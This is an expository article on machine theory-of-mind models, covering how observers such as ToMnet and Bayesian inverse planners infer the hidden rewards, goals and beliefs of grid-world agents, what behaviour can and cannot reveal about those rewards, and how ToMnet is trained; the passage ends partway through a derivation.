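# Testing whether learned models of other agents infer hidden rewards and goals

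## What the observer sees and what it must infer

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as desires and beliefs, to others and so make sense of what they do. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* traces the term to 1978, when the psychologists Premack and Woodruff asked whether a chimpanzee had this ability. A machine theory-of-mind model is a program that watches another agent act and predicts what that agent will do next. The program under test is called the observer, and the agent it watches is called the target agent. Researchers run many of the tests in grid worlds, which are small simulated boards of squares where an agent moves one step at a time among walls and objects.

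*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) tests a neural network observer on 11-by-11 boards, each with four coloured objects. The observer sees a target agent make a single walk on one board, then must predict which object the agent will eat on a new board, where the walls and objects are in different places. In one trial, the agent went out of its way to eat a distant orange object, and the observer predicted that it would eat the orange object wherever it started on the new board. In another, the agent took the shortest path to a green object, and the observer predicted that it would generally eat whatever was nearby.

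The two predictions differ because agents were penalized for walking. An object gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 and ended the episode. Each step subtracted 0.01 from the reward of most agents, but Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of them a penalty of 0.5 per step. A twelve-step detour therefore subtracts 0.12 from an ordinary agent's reward and 6 from a heavily penalized agent's, far more than any object gives. So the long walk to orange is evidence both that this agent has the small penalty and that it values orange highly. The short walk to green is ambiguous, because the agent may like green or may be avoiding a longer walk.

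### The parts of a trial

Such trials use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how an agent can act to collect reward. The state is the arrangement of the whole board at one moment, including the agent's position. An action is a single move: up, down, left, right or stay. A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. The reward is the number the agent gains or loses as it acts. An agent that plans chooses actions based on the total reward it expects over the whole episode, often giving less weight to later rewards.

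Rabinowitz and colleagues define the board by its states, its actions and the rules for how states change, and the agent by what it can see, its reward function, how much it discounts the future, and its policy. Because the reward function belongs to the agent, two agents on the same board can pursue different objects. The observer sees all states and actions but not the agent's reward function, policy or identity.

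A hidden parameter is any number or label that shapes a target agent's behaviour and that only the experimenter knows. In the opening trial, the hidden parameters are the agent's rewards for the four objects and its step cost. In other experiments, they are how far the agent can see or how reliably it picks its best action. When several agents share a board, the hidden parameters also include each agent's own reward (what it gains for itself) and its altruism level (the weight it puts on the rewards of others). They may also include its social rank, which determines who gets a contested object.

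When an agent sees only part of the state (partial observability), its behaviour depends on what it believes as well as what it wants. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hungry student on a grid-world campus. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, serve the campus, which has only two parking spots. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen people who watched this path judged that he wanted Mexican food most, although the Mexican truck was in neither spot, and that he had probably believed it was behind the building. An observer that assumed he knew where every truck was could not explain his path.

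In the orange-object trial, the agents saw the whole board, so ignorance could not explain a detour and the observer had to infer only rewards and costs.

### Goals, reward functions and preference orders

An observer might infer an agent's goal, its reward function or its preference order. People don't distinguish between these in everyday speech. A goal is a state of the world that the agent tries to bring about. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) worked with goals, giving their agent a small penalty for every step until it reached a particular spot in a maze. A reward function contains more information because it assigns a number to every outcome, including those the agent never chooses. A preference order ranks the outcomes but doesn't specify how much better one is than another.

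The differences between rewards matter when objects lie at different distances. Suppose two agents both rank orange above green above blue. The first gets rewards of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for these objects, and the second gets 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Each step subtracts 0.01, and orange is ten steps farther away than green, so choosing orange adds a penalty of 0.10. The first agent goes to orange because the reward there is 0.5 higher than for green. For the second agent it is only 0.05 higher, so that agent goes to green. The two agents have the same ranking but pursue different goals on this board, so an observer that had learned only the ranking would get one of them wrong.

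Economists connect rankings to numbers through representation theorems. These show that a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can represent any preference order that obeys certain axioms of rationality (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). Many sets of numbers can represent a bare ranking of three objects, as the two agents above show.

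Researchers disagree about which mental state a reward function should represent. The psychologist Jara-Ettinger writes in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* that earlier models have treated it as a goal, a desire or an intention tied to one context. He adds that a single number per state represents some desires poorly. Someone may enjoy coffee only after eating, or like it with milk or with sugar but never with both. Grid-world experiments mostly avoid this problem by giving the target agent preferences that a short list of numbers can fully describe.

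### Observers that invert a planner

One family of observers starts from an assumption about how agents plan. Given a goal and a board, a planning model yields the actions an agent would probably take. The observer runs this in reverse, from the actions to the goal, by means of Bayes' rule. In the form that Baker and colleagues used for their mazes:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, board}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, board}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{board})$$

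The last term is the prior, the plausibility of the goal before the agent has moved. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the results so they add up to one. To predict further behaviour, it works out what the agent would do under each candidate goal and averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of its goal. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) applied an early version of the method to new situations and changed constraints, the same kind of test as the new board in the opening trial.

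Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns behaviour from a reward function. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) sets out a Bayesian version in which the candidates are whole reward functions instead of single goals. Bayesian theory of mind extends the inference to beliefs. In the food-truck model, the likelihood combines what the student can see from where he stands, how what he sees changes his beliefs, and how he plans given those beliefs and his desires.

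All of this needs a figure for how likely an agent is to take each action, and an agent that never errs is a poor assumption, because one stray step would then rule out the true goal for good. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better actions more often:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action being evaluated, and *a′* runs over all the actions open to the agent in that state. *Q(s,a)* is the action value, the total net reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* now and acts well afterwards. The exponential function, exp, turns each value into a positive weight, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses higher-value actions. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity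 its choices become optimal, as *Human irrationality* (2021) describes.

A small calculation shows how β affects the inference. An agent stands at a fork, and the observer thinks it equally likely to be an orange-lover or a green-lover. For an orange-lover, the step towards orange has a value of 0.6 and the step towards green 0.2. For a green-lover, the values are reversed. The agent steps towards orange. With β at 5, an orange-lover takes that step with probability 0.88 and a green-lover with probability 0.12, so the observer's belief that the agent is an orange-lover rises from 0.5 to 0.88. With β at 1, the same step raises that belief only to 0.60, and with β at 0 the step gives no information. Doubling every value while halving β would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, which is one of several limits on what behaviour can reveal.

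Critics object that people's errors are not random noise of this sort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list systematic departures, such as loss aversion and the effect of how a choice is framed, and doubt that any single β can account for them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a partial fix, varying β from one human judgement to the next according to how reliable each is likely to be. The formula also describes an agent that fails to maximize its rewards, but does not describe how an agent learns what those rewards are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) therefore adds the assumption that the agent's estimates of *Q* approach the true values over time.

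These objections are weaker in a grid world, because the experimenter can program the target agent to follow the formula exactly. But the observer then starts with a correct theory of its target, which nobody can provide when the target is a person.

### Observers that learn from many agents

The other family makes no such assumption. It trains a neural network to predict the actions of a large number of agents, adjusting the network when its predictions are wrong. The network learns what the agents have in common and how to use a few observations of a new agent to distinguish it from the others. ToMnet, the network in the opening trial, belongs to this family. Rabinowitz and colleagues contrast it with earlier work that relied on hand-made models of agents as noisy but rational planners.

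Inverting a planner takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate. A neural network does most of its computation during training and is quick afterwards, but it needs a great many examples. Jara-Ettinger put the number at 32 million for state-of-the-art neural inference to match the goal inference of a six-month-old, or about 175,000 labelled episodes for every day of the infant's life. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers believe networks can learn the irrational side of behaviour without anyone having to specify it.

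The important difference for testing is what each observer outputs. An observer that inverts a planner outputs a probability for each candidate reward function, which the experimenter can compare directly with the true one. A neural observer outputs predictions of behaviour, and any information it has inferred about rewards is in its internal representations, if it has inferred any. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that their network does not have to infer the reward function to predict well.

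A much cruder method can predict well. Baker and colleagues compared their maze models with a simple rule that takes the agent's goal to be whatever object it last moved towards. On many paths the rule and the models made similar predictions, so the experimenters had to include more complicated paths to tell them apart.

### Why researchers use small boards

In a grid world, the experimenter writes the target agent's reward function and can check the observer's inferences against it. Studies with human targets lack this check because the person's true rewards are unknown. The two Bayesian studies of mazes and food trucks instead compared their models' inferences with the judgements of people who watched the same animations. A model can match those judgements even when they are wrong.

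An experimenter can also change one feature of a board and leave the rest alone. In one maze from Baker and colleagues, seventeen squares by nine, an agent walked around a solid wall, with goals A and B on the far side. Until it had passed the wall, people gave A and B similar probabilities, because the path so far was essentially the shortest way to either. The experimenters then opened a gap in the wall and showed the same path. People now thought B much less likely early on, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The agent's movements were identical, so the difference in judgement must come from reasoning about a route the agent could have taken but did not.

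Baker and colleagues concede that such mazes greatly simplify the task of understanding real-world action. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose grid worlds because they are simple and easy to control. They expected their constructions to carry over to richer settings but had not shown this as of 2018.

### The interest from alignment

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, care about this inference because a system meant to serve people needs some representation of what they want, and writing one by hand is error-prone. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of human behaviour as evidence about the reward function a person has in mind. When someone switches a robot off in a panic, for example, the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language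 models, uses much the same reasoning. Developers fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decisions for such work.

Researchers disagree about how much an observer would achieve by correctly inferring a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a reward function may fail to capture even one person's values. If they are right, an observer could recover the function that best fits someone's choices and still misunderstand that person.

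People also want to know what artificial agents are pursuing. Rabinowitz and colleagues hoped that an observer could watch an opaque system and describe its behaviour in terms a person can follow. The grid-world tests are closer to this use than to inferring what humans want, because the target agents are also artificial.

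## Decide what behaviour can reveal

Many reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, and an observer that sees only behaviour cannot tell which of them the target agent has. An experimenter therefore cannot score the observer's answer just by comparing it with the true reward function, even in a grid world where the experimenter wrote that function. Suppose the true rewards are 0.7 for orange and 0.2 for green, and the observer answers 0.8 and 0.3. An agent that always eats exactly one object would act identically under both sets of rewards, so marking the answer wrong would penalize the observer for missing something that behaviour could not reveal.

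A hidden parameter is identifiable if enough behaviour of the given kind would determine it. The amount can be unlimited, because the question is what remains uncertain once the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a general way to answer this. They sort all possible reward functions into groups, where every function in a group produces the same behaviour. An observer can at best find the right group. That is enough if all the functions in each group imply the same answer to the experimenter's question, such as which object the agent likes best. Skalse and Abate call this ambiguity tolerance.

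The groups depend on how the agent turns rewards into actions. According to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent does this in one of three ways: it always acts optimally, it follows the Boltzmann formula, or it earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus leads the agent to avoid plans that a single slip would ruin.

### Scale and reliability

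Suppose a target agent passes a blue object 2 steps away and goes to a pink one 6 steps away. Each step costs 0.01, so the longer walk costs an extra 0.04. The observer considers two hypotheses and thinks them equally likely: pink is worth 0.5 more to this agent than blue, or 0.5 less. After the walking costs, pink is 0.46 ahead under "more" and 0.54 behind under "less". If the observer treats the walk as a single choice between two objects, the Boltzmann formula becomes

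$$P(\text{pink}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,\Delta)}$$

where Δ is pink's net advantage. With β at 5, the agent goes to pink with probability 0.909 under "more" and 0.063 under "less". Bayes' rule then gives "more" a probability of 0.909 / (0.909 + 0.063), or about 0.94. With β at 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.557 and 0.433, and the observer ends up at about 0.56, hardly above where it started. An observer that thinks both values of β equally likely ends up at 0.75.

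Watching more walks cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, because the two enter the formula only as a product. Multiplying β by any positive number *k* and dividing all the rewards and costs by *k* leaves every probability unchanged. The agent with β at 0.5, a gap of 0.5 between pink and blue, and a step cost of 0.01 chooses pink with probability 0.557. So does an agent with β at 5, a gap of 0.05 and a step cost of 0.001. The first agent has stronger preferences and chooses less carefully than the second, but their choice probabilities are the same on every board.

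Walks at several distances can still reveal something. Write *d* for the reward gap, *c* for the step cost and *m* for the number of extra steps to pink. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pink})}{P(\text{blue})} = \beta\,(d - c\,m)$$

The left side equals βd when *m* is zero and falls by βc each time *m* increases by one. Dividing βd by βc gives *d/c*, the gap measured in steps, which is 50 for both agents above. An experimenter who wants the gap as an absolute number has to tell the observer either the step cost or β.

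Multiplying all rewards and costs by the same positive number does not change the behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider this ambiguity unproblematic, along with the addition of a constant, because the preference order survives. In grid worlds, however, the effect of a constant depends on where it is added. Adding 0.01 to the reward of every object is harmless if the agent always eats one, but adding it to the reward for every step would cancel the step cost, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a shorter path.

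### Potential-based shaping

A less obvious transformation moves reward around the board without changing what the agent does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit it to work by Ng and colleagues from 1999. Assign any number Φ(*s*), the potential, to each state *s*. Then replace the reward *R* for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* with

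$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. An optimal agent has the same best policies under *R′* as under *R*.

An example world has four squares in a row: start, plain, grey and pink. The pink object gives a reward of 0.70, each step gives −0.01, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The potential is 0.30 on the grey square and 0 everywhere else.

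| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to plain | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Plain to grey | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| Grey to pink | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Total | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The shaped function adds a reward when the agent arrives on the grey square and takes away the same amount when it leaves. Stepping from plain to grey and back earns 0.29 and then loses 0.31, a net loss of 0.02, the same as for any two wasted steps. A route that avoids the grey square has the same total as before. The agent therefore walks the same way under both functions, so its walks cannot show that an observer is wrong to report a fondness for grey squares.

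Cao and colleagues worked out how much freedom this leaves for agents whose choices are partly random. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of value for each state, exactly one reward function yields both. An observed policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. On an open 11-by-11 board with five actions, where the state is just the agent's position, a reward function has 605 numbers. The policy supplies four independent probabilities per square, or 484, which leaves 121 numbers undetermined.

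### Outcomes the agent never reaches

Even if the observer knows how the agent chooses, shaping and one other kind of reward change can't be detected from behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the analysis to boards with infinitely many states, finds that the other kind is a change to the reward for anything that has no chance of happening under the agent's policy. For example, an object sealed behind walls could be worth 1 or −1,000, and the agent would behave the same way.

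An optimal agent leaves much more than this unexplored. If it always walks to pink when pink is four steps farther than blue, pink must be worth at least 0.04 more, but gaps of 0.05 and 0.9 would fit this behaviour equally well. A Boltzmann agent sometimes chooses the worse object, and how often it does so is evidence about the gap, but gathering that evidence can take many walks. With β at 5, the agent chooses an object worth 1 less than another at the same distance about once in 150 walks.

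### Reward and rationality

The calculations so far assumed that the agent tends to choose what it values more. Suppose the observer drops that assumption and thinks β is as likely to be −5 as 5. An agent with β at −5 reliably picks the worse option. The walk to pink now has a probability of exactly 0.5 whether pink is worth 0.5 more or 0.5 less, so the observer learns nothing from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this point in full generality and call the proof trivial. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which includes the agent's biases and mistakes and turns the reward function into a policy. They suppose the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, so it can predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching. Any reward function is still compatible with that policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward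 function and outputs that policy.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores rewards and happens to output the right policy seems contrived. Most of their paper explains why this does not work. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given any pair that fits, a program can obtain the policy just by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But starting from the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to build some absurd pairs:

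- a planner that outputs this policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most at that moment, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays least at that moment, with the negative of that reward.

All of these are close to the minimum length, so a preference for short programs cannot exclude them. It also cannot separate a reward function from its opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner seek what it used to avoid leaves the behaviour unchanged, and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. For example, the agent that valued pink 0.5 more becomes one that values pink 0.5 less, earns 0.01 for every step, and reliably chooses the lower total.

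The result depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language the true pair could be by far the shortest. They go further and conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the absurd pairs, so that simplicity favours the wrong answer. Their evidence is that such an account would have to include details such as how much stronger one bias is for chocolate than for wine, and that people have long looked for a simple account without finding one. The conjecture has less force in a grid world, where the target agent is a short planner applied to a handful of numbers. Its true description should be roughly as short as the absurd ones, so simplicity would not favour either.

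When different rewards explain an agent's behaviour equally well, an observer that only predicts the behaviour doesn't need to choose between them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, compares this to having two physical theories that give identical predictions. No data will ever change the theories' relative probability, and for prediction it doesn't matter which one a person uses. But the choice of reward matters a great deal for a system that then maximizes the reward it inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, such a system could lose at least half as much reward as in the worst possible case.

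### Ways to narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann propose building a few normative assumptions, such as a positive β, into the observer to help it infer preferences. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they cannot come from observation alone. People must share such assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and their judgements often agree. Jara-Ettinger, working from psychology, similarly argues that actions alone do not show how many costs and rewards are involved, so an observer needs strong prior knowledge of which kinds usually matter.

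In a grid world, the experimenter can supply such assumptions and know they are true. The agents in most of these tests receive rewards from a few objects and the same penalty for every step. The function that favours the grey square gives different rewards for stepping onto different empty squares, so an observer that knows what kind of reward function to expect can reject it.

However, Skalse and Abate found that even a slight error about the discount factor, or about how the environment responds to actions, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose an agent values pink at 0.7 and blue at 0.5 but multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. If pink is four steps farther away than blue, it counts for only 0.46 against blue's 0.5, so the agent takes blue. An observer that assumes an optimal agent with no discounting will conclude that pink is worth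 at most 0.04 more than blue, when the true gap is 0.2. Skalse and Abate also review attempts to get the planner right. Chan and colleagues confirmed by experiment in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour can produce large errors and that a more accurate one produces smaller errors. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data in a separate step, and met serious practical difficulties.

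Another remedy is to watch the agent in several environments, which in most grid-world tests means moving the objects and walls. Suppose each step costs 0.01. If an optimal agent takes the pink object when it is up to 15 steps farther away than the blue one, but takes blue when the difference is 16, the gap between their rewards must be between 0.15 and 0.16. On an open 11-by-11 board, one object can be at most 19 steps farther away than another, so the experimenter cannot measure any gap above 0.19. Longer mazes or a higher step cost would extend the range.

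Changing how moves work can even expose shaping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* argues that an agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments can identify its reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same altered reward function, because at least two reward functions then fit everything the observer has seen.

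Suppose that a second board has a conveyor that carries any agent stepping right from the plain square over the grey one and straight to pink. If an agent's extra 0.30 comes from the act of stepping right, it gains the 0.30 on this board and never loses it again. It will therefore pass up better objects to go that way, and its behaviour reveals the extra reward. But if the 0.30 comes from landing on the grey square, the conveyor skips both the gain and the later loss, so the two reward functions still produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate, who allow a reward to depend on where a move ends, point out that the result of Cao and colleagues covers only rewards of the first kind.

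Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, also take it as settled that a single agent's rewards are identifiable only up to shaping unless the dynamics vary. They then turn to groups, where each agent's concern for the others is also unknown. However, observing agents in more varied environments does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because they already assume the observer knows the agent's behaviour in every situation.

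The observer may also have evidence from outside the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she has to call or fold. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money, or perhaps because she wants to please Bob by letting him win a large pot. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. Suppose Alice is a program and the observer can read its code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Her call is consistent with both motives, but the observer can tell them apart by reading the code if the variable named for her chance of winning really does represent that chance. For a neural network or a brain, establishing what an internal variable represents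 is also a hard problem.

### When a false belief looks like a preference

An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its planner, so different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and wrongly believed that the library was open. Or he may have been almost sure that it was closed, but needed the book so badly that he went anyway. Baker and colleagues call the problem of inferring both belief and desire "fundamentally ill-posed".

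An agent's beliefs and preferences trade off against each other. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to check for a pink object behind a wall. Ignoring the walk back, its expected gain is the probability that pink is there times how much more reward pink gives than the alternative. An agent that sees an even chance of a 0.2 improvement expects to gain 0.10. An agent that sees a one-in-eight chance of a 0.8 improvement expects the same gain, so both will accept the same detours.

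The food-truck experiment tests how people handle this ambiguity. Until the student turns back from the Lebanese truck, he looks like someone who loves Lebanese food and knows where to find it. An observer that assumes he knows where every truck is will wrongly conclude that he prefers Lebanese food, when he was acting on a false belief about where the Mexican truck was.

Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios for their 2017 version by combining different building layouts, starting points, paths and truck positions. They analysed the 73 that made sense as rational behaviour. Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck, on a seven-point scale. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Baker and colleagues then compared the average ratings with the output of their full Bayesian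 model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the student's motion only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made its account of desires worse, as one would expect if people infer beliefs and desires together. The 2011 paper reports a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs in the full model, and 0.67 and 0.11 in the version where the student knows everything. This should not count as independent confirmation, because the two papers appear to analyse the same data. Both describe 17 participants, one of them excluded, and 78 scenarios.

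The correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between types of scenario. There are seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and people's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios barely correlated with the ratings (0.07). For beliefs, the motion cues did as well as the full model, although they needed ten weights fitted to people's answers.

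A second experiment gives stronger evidence against the simpler models. Baker and colleagues showed 176 online participants an agent's path, told them which food carts it preferred, and asked them to work out where each hidden cart was. Some carts might be closed, so an agent could walk away from its favourite. The correlation with participants' answers was 0.91 for the full model, 0.61 for the motion-cue model, this time with 48 fitted weights, and 0.63 and 0.46 for the other two models.

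The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so no true desires or beliefs lay behind them. A test with programmed agents has a true answer, but the same ambiguity arises if the agents see only part of the board. The experimenter can remove the ambiguity by letting the target agent see the whole board, or can have the observer infer the agent's beliefs too.

### Choosing what to score

Under a workable rule that follows from Skalse and Abate's grouping, the experimenter scores the most detailed answer that is the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour. In a grid world, the experimenter can check this before testing any observer by simulating pairs of target agents with different hidden parameters on all the boards the observer will see. If two agents behave identically on every board, the scoring has to accept either agent's parameters for both.

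An experimenter can fairly expect the observer to infer the full reward function if the observer knows how the agent plans and what it can see, only a few objects carry reward, and a known step penalty or a known β sets the scale. The experimenter must also place the objects on the boards so that the agent sometimes takes each one and sometimes refuses it. Even then, if the agents always eat exactly one object, the experimenter should accept answers that differ from the true rewards by the same amount for every object.

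If nothing sets the scale of the rewards, or the boards are too small to measure the differences between rewards, the experimenter should ask for the agent's preference order instead. Inferring this order still requires assuming that the agent tends to choose what it values, and the order should include only objects the agent has had a real chance to choose between.

When the agent's planner or beliefs are unknown, the experimenter can still test whether the observer predicts its behaviour in new situations. The observer doesn't have to choose between rival explanations if they all predict the same action, but their predictions may differ on a board very different from the earlier ones. Skalse and Abate found that a learned reward is safe to use in the environment it came from but isn't guaranteed to carry over to another. An optimal agent that once walked four extra steps for pink might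 or might not walk fifteen, depending on whether the gap is 0.05 or 0.9. If the observer has seen only that walk, the experimenter should either show it more walks or leave the fifteen-step board out of the test.

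## Train an observer on a population of agents

In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet, the neural observer in the opening trial, on a large population of artificial agents. Researchers often copy its design in later observers or use it as a baseline.

The training method is meta-learning. Each training example is an encounter with one agent. The network receives records of that agent's past episodes, sometimes none, and the current state of a new board. It predicts what the agent will do there, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the prediction error. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights, learned from many agents, to a Bayesian prior over agents, and the network's summary of one agent to a posterior.

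### The boards and the agents

In the experiments on goals, a program places up to four walls at random on each 11-by-11 board, then adds four coloured objects and the agent. The episode ends when the agent eats any object, or after 31 steps if it has eaten nothing. Walls sometimes keep the agent from reaching its favourite object, or any object at all.

Each agent's rewards for the four objects come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that add up to one. Its concentration parameter controls how evenly the total is shared. A high value gives four similar rewards, while a low value gives nearly everything to one object. Rabinowitz and colleagues set it to 0.01, so about 87% of agents value a single object at more than 0.99. Agents also lose 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall.

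Because the rewards are so lopsided, an ordinary agent almost always goes to its favourite object if it can get there, since even a 30-step walk reduces its total reward by only 0.30. The observer therefore has to infer little more than which of the four colours is the favourite, and the agent's walks provide almost no evidence of how it ranks the other three objects. If a wall cuts off the favourite, the remaining rewards are usually so small that the agent takes whatever is nearest to end the episode and avoid further move penalties.

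The agents plan by value iteration. This algorithm gives every square a provisional value, then repeatedly resets each value to the best that one move can achieve, counting the immediate reward and the value of the square where the move ends. For an agent that gets 1 from pink, the square beside the pink object settles at 0.99, the next one out at 0.98, and so on. The agent always moves towards the highest value and breaks ties at random. Its choices are optimal, without the Boltzmann noise that many Bayesian observers assume.

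### Three networks in one

ToMnet receives each step of a past episode as a stack of eleven grids, each the size of the board. One grid marks the walls, four mark the objects and one marks the agent. The other five each represent one possible action, and the grid for the action taken is filled with ones.

The character net takes an agent's past episodes as input. Convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns anywhere on the board, process each step of an episode. An LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next, then combines the steps in order. The result for each episode is a list of two or eight numbers, depending on the experiment. The network adds these lists together to get the character embedding, its summary of the agent, so the order of the episodes makes no difference. The size of the numbers in the embedding can reflect how much evidence there was.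 With no past episodes, the embedding is all zeros.

The mental state net reads the current episode so far, because an agent with limited sight may act differently depending on what it has already come across. Its output keeps the layout of the board, with 32 numbers for each square, so it can record where something happened. Rabinowitz and colleagues left this net out of the experiments on random agents and on goals, where an agent's next action did not depend on what it had already seen.

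The prediction net takes the two embeddings and the current board and makes three predictions:

- the next action, as a probability for each of the five moves;
- the object eaten, as a probability for each object that the agent will eat it before the episode ends;
- the squares the agent will visit from now on.

The format for the future squares is the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. It is a map of the board that shows how much of its remaining time the agent will spend on each square, with more weight on the near future:

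$$SR_\gamma(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{k}\, I(s_{t+k}=s)$$

*t* is the present step and *T* is the last step of the episode. The indicator *I* equals 1 if the agent is on square *s* after *k* more steps and 0 otherwise, and *Z* makes the map add up to 1. The discount factor γ is set for the map and need not match the agent's own. If the agent has three squares left on its path, including the one it is on, they get 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 with γ at 0.5, and about a third each with γ at 0.99. ToMnet predicts three maps, with γ at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so it has to predict both where the agent is about to step and where it is heading.

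Each prediction has its own loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\log \hat\pi(a)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{object}} = \sum_{k} -\log \hat p(c_k)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{squares}} = \sum_{\gamma}\sum_{s} -SR_\gamma(s)\,\log \widehat{SR}_\gamma(s)$$

The hats mark the network's predictions. In the action loss, *a* is the move the agent made. The loss is 0.11 if the network gave this move a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 if it gave all five moves the same probability. In the object loss, *c<sub>k</sub>* records whether the agent ate object *k*. The loss for future squares compares the predicted map with the path the agent took. The three losses have equal weight in training.

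None of them includes the agent's reward function. The network trains only on events that a bystander could record: a move, an eaten object, a path. If the network contains information about rewards, it is because that information helped to predict behaviour. To look for it, an experimenter has to examine the character embedding or infer it from the predictions.

This kind of learning takes a lot of data. In all but the simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on 2 million batches of 16 agents each. That makes 32 million encounters, the number Jara-Ettinger used in his comparison with infants.

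### Random agents and the best possible answer

The agents in the first experiment had no goals. Each chose among the five actions with fixed probabilities, regardless of the board. These probabilities also came from a Dirichlet distribution. With a concentration of 0.01, one agent might nearly always go left and another nearly always up. With a concentration of 3, most agents mixed their moves. Rabinowitz and colleagues call each concentration setting a species, and they trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each. The network received between zero and ten single moves by an agent, each on a different board, and had to predict the agent's first move on a new board.

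For these agents, it is possible to calculate the best answer exactly. After *N* observed moves, of which *n* were to the left, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{n + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}$$

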